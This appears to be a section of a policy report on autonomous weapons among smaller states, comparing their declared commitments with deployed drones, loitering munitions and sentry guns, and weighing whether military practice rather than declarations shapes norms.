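Eight smaller states provide a rough check on whether states that endorse a declaration also show restraint in practice. Some of these states' weapons are loitering munitions, drones that circle over an area and then crash into a target.

| State | Main threat or rival | Documented systems | Endorsed REAIM in 2023 / 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Russia | Drones that can finish an attack after losing contact with the pilot | No / Yes |
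| Israel | Hamas, Hezbollah and Iran | Anti-radar munitions and targeting software | No / No |
| Türkiye | Kurdish armed groups and the war in Syria | The Kargu-2, and larger piloted drones | Yes / Yes |
| South Korea | North Korea | Sentry guns that find targets by themselves | Yes / Yes |
| India | China and Pakistan | Software that ranks threats, and Israeli loitering munitions | No / No |
| Pakistan | India | Imported and home-built drones | No / Yes |
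| Azerbaijan | Armenia | Israeli loitering munitions and Turkish piloted drones | Yes / No |
| Armenia | Azerbaijan | Small loitering munitions | Yes / Yes |

Whether a state endorsed the documents does not show how cautious it is. Türkiye and South Korea endorsed both and kept developing weapons, while India endorsed neither but says much the same about human responsibility. All three have an enemy or a nearby war that gives them a military reason to want the systems.

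Israel was building autonomous weapons long before negotiations about them began. Its Harpy, a loitering munition that dates from around 1990, flies to an area, detects enemy radar and dives on the source. The crew chooses the area and the kinds of radar to attack, but nobody approves each target. The Harpy therefore fits the definition of an autonomous weapon, although it attacks equipment rather than people. Israel sold it to China, India, South Korea and Türkiye.

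Israel also uses targeting software, but a person formally makes the decision. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported, from interviews with intelligence officers, that one such program, Lavender, had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some officers said they had spent about 20 seconds checking a target. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants, described the software as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said that analysts examined each target independently. If the officers are right, Israel could truthfully promise that people approve targets even though they contribute very little to the decision.

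In Ukraine, the main reason to make drones more autonomous is Russian jamming. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes target recognition and help with navigation as routine there, and estimates that drones carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides. Another reason is to save labour, since sending one small drone to a target can take three to six people. As an alternative to autonomy, both armies fly many drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which keeps the pilot in control despite jamming.

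Most of the evidence from Azerbaijan's defeat of Armenia in 2020 is about remotely piloted weapons, although the war is often remembered as a victory for autonomous ones. Turkish TB2 drones had human pilots. The Harop, an Israeli loitering munition that Azerbaijan had already used in 2016, can home in on radar, but it also carries a camera that lets an operator pick a target or call off the attack. Azerbaijan's main drone suppliers, Turkey and Israel, were smaller states too, so a limit that only the leading powers accepted would not have kept these drones out of the war.

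In May 2025, India and Pakistan attacked each other with large numbers of drones for the first time. Grantland and colleagues cite reports that Indian forces used AI to combine sensor data, predict where targets would be and rank threats, mostly to support human decisions. India also reportedly fired Israeli loitering munitions, including the Harpy, at Pakistani radars. Pakistan said it had shot down dozens of Israeli-made drones, and India said Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 drones in one night, some of them apparently Turkish.

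Pakistan was the first state to call for a ban on autonomous weapons, in 2013, so it was not following a leading power's example. A ban that also bound its larger, richer rival would suit Pakistan. Without one, Pakistan has continued to develop its own military AI.

South Korea tested armed sentry guns along its border with North Korea from about 2010. One model could detect people and fire without an operator, though South Korean officials said a soldier would always give the order. The country's supply of conscripts is shrinking, so it would have a reason to automate guard duty even if the United States or China limited their own military AI.

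American restraint in exporting armed drones delayed some buyers but created an opening for other sellers, as expected under the competition route. For years the United States refused to sell armed drones to Türkiye, partly because of opposition in Congress. Türkiye built its own and then sold one model, the TB2, to more than thirty countries. China sold armed drones to several states in the Middle East that the United States had also turned down. In July 2020 the United States relaxed its export rules.

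### Attacks that nobody can confirm

There is no public proof that a weapon has killed a person without a human selecting the target. The best-known possible case is the use of the Kargu-2 drone in Libya. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that armed drones and weapons such as the Kargu-2 had hunted retreating fighters in 2020, and that these weapons could attack without a data link to their operator. But the panel did not establish that anyone had used the Kargu-2's autonomous mode, or that it had killed someone. The chief executive of STM, which makes the Kargu-2, said the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed the button.

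The Ukrainian company Saker said in 2023 that its drones had carried out a few strikes without human approval. Nobody outside the company publicly confirmed this. Manufacturers can gain customers by exaggerating their drones' autonomy, while armies may have legal or diplomatic reasons to understate it.

Specialists can be inconsistent about what armies have fielded. CSIS writes that nobody has fielded a drone that does everything itself, from planning its route to choosing how to strike, and that Russia's V2U comes closest. Later in the same paper, it says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Part of the difficulty is defining full autonomy, because a drone can select its own target and still need people to plan its route.

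Video of a strike may show a drone hitting a vehicle, but it usually cannot show whether a pilot or a program picked the vehicle. Investigators may find a chip in the wreckage that can recognise targets, but this does not prove that the software made the choice on that flight. The best records are the operator's logs, which armies rarely release. Restraint is also hard to verify. If Türkiye turned off a drone's autonomous mode after endorsing a declaration, outsiders would probably not know.

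The Pentagon must report to Congress each year on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, and must tell Congress when it waives the senior review. Most smaller states have no comparable public requirement. A count of violations could therefore mislead by finding the most in the countries with the freest press.

### Practice as a source of norms

In a 2018 article and the book *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* (2022), the political scientists Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argue that armies help make norms by designing, testing and using weapons, so it is a mistake to look for norms mainly in declarations. What armies do repeatedly comes to look normal, and it can change what people consider an acceptable degree of human control before diplomats discuss it. The usual account, by contrast, is that campaigners or governments propose a norm and armies later adapt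 to it.

The main example is air defence. Missiles can arrive so quickly that an operator has only seconds to decide, so since the Cold War armies have used systems that detect, rank and sometimes engage threats automatically. Operators increasingly became supervisors who could stop the machine but had little time or information to judge its decisions. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British aircraft and an American one, killing three airmen. The accidents led to changes, but armies kept using the Patriot and similar systems, and few governments questioned this kind of automation.

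If Bode and Huelss are right, smaller states will pay more attention to what leading powers deploy than to what they promise. In 2026, American practice differed from American promises. The Pentagon now requires AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and it took action against Anthropic when the company insisted on keeping its models out of fully autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The dispute was as much about how the Pentagon could use the models in the future as about how it uses them now. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the Pentagon is not publicly known to be using such models inside autonomous weapons.

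The Pentagon is also planning an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September. It would bring scattered drone programmes together under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that under a memo of 30 November, officials must choose its commander by 7 January and have it operating by 1 October 2027. Such a command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass a law. The army, navy and other services are each to add their own command beneath it, according to Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

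CSIS reports that the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group started in late 2025 with $225 million, and that the Pentagon then requested roughly $54 billion for it for fiscal year 2027. China also appears to be developing autonomous weapons. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* cites Georgetown University researchers who read thousands of Chinese military procurement requests and found prototypes for piloting unmanned vehicles and for identifying and striking targets. Both countries would struggle to reconcile these programmes with asking India or Türkiye to hold back.

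Leading powers have often copied smaller states. South Korea set up a drone command in 2023, and Ukraine made unmanned systems a separate branch of its armed forces in 2024. Russia followed in 2025, and the American command is still a plan. Ukraine's Delta software, which links drones, sensors and commanders, began in 2016 as a digital map made by volunteers. CSIS reports that Russia is building an equivalent and that the US Army secretary has praised Delta as better than the fragmented American systems. Russia now mass-produces Iran's Shahed attack drone, and the United States has built a similar one and sent it to the Middle East.

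This supports the idea that practice spreads, but undermines the assumption that it spreads down from the strongest states. Armies copied weapons that had worked in recent wars, whichever state had them. The Shahed is not autonomous in the relevant sense, since a person normally sets its target beforehand. If the leading powers stopped deploying such weapons, they would remove two or three influential examples, but Ukrainian, Turkish, Israeli and Iranian ones would remain.

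A state can also copy a useful weapon without accepting a norm. An air force may buy a drone because it is cheap, without considering whether the drone should choose targets. To show that practice has created a norm, researchers would need to find governments treating that practice as a standard, for example by defending reduced human control on the grounds that other respectable armies already accept it. Without such a check, any widespread weapon could be taken as support for Bode and Huelss's argument. Air defence systems meet this test fairly well, because governments in Geneva often cite them as acceptable forms of automation that a treaty should leave alone.

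### States that held back

Some governments, buyers and institutions have chosen more human control than the technology required. DoDaam, a South Korean company, originally built its Super aEgis II sentry gun to fire automatically. Its engineers told the BBC in 2015 that every customer had asked for safeguards because they feared the gun would make a mistake. The company then made the gun require a person to enter a password before it could fire. These customers, several of them in the Middle East, wanted to protect their own people and did not need an American example to ask for safeguards.

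In 2018 more than fifty AI researchers in other countries announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university that had opened a research centre with the arms company Hanwha Systems. They called it off after the university's president promised that KAIST would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. The same year Belgium's parliament asked the government to keep fully autonomous weapons out of the Belgian armed forces. This went further than any leading power had accepted, though Belgium had no such weapons to give up.

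The German military leased Israeli drones that could carry missiles, but the Social Democrats blocked a plan to arm them in December 2020. The United States had used armed drones for almost two decades by then, so Germany's restraint went against a leading power's practice. German lawmakers approved the missiles in April 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. These drones are piloted remotely, so the case offers little evidence about autonomy, but it suggests that restraint with purely domestic support can give way quickly when the threat grows.

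The clearest case of a leading power changing a smaller state's conduct is American pressure on Israel over its sale of Harpy drones to China. The United States had barred arms sales to China since 1989, but Israel sold it the drones in the 1990s. When Israel took some of them back for work in 2004, the United States objected that they could threaten Taiwan and American forces. It suspended cooperation with Israel on several projects, including the F-35 fighter. Israel agreed in 2005 to tighten its controls, passed a new arms export law in 2007 and has since largely stayed out of the Chinese arms market. The threat of losing American technology stopped, within about a year, a trade that fifteen years of American restraint had not.
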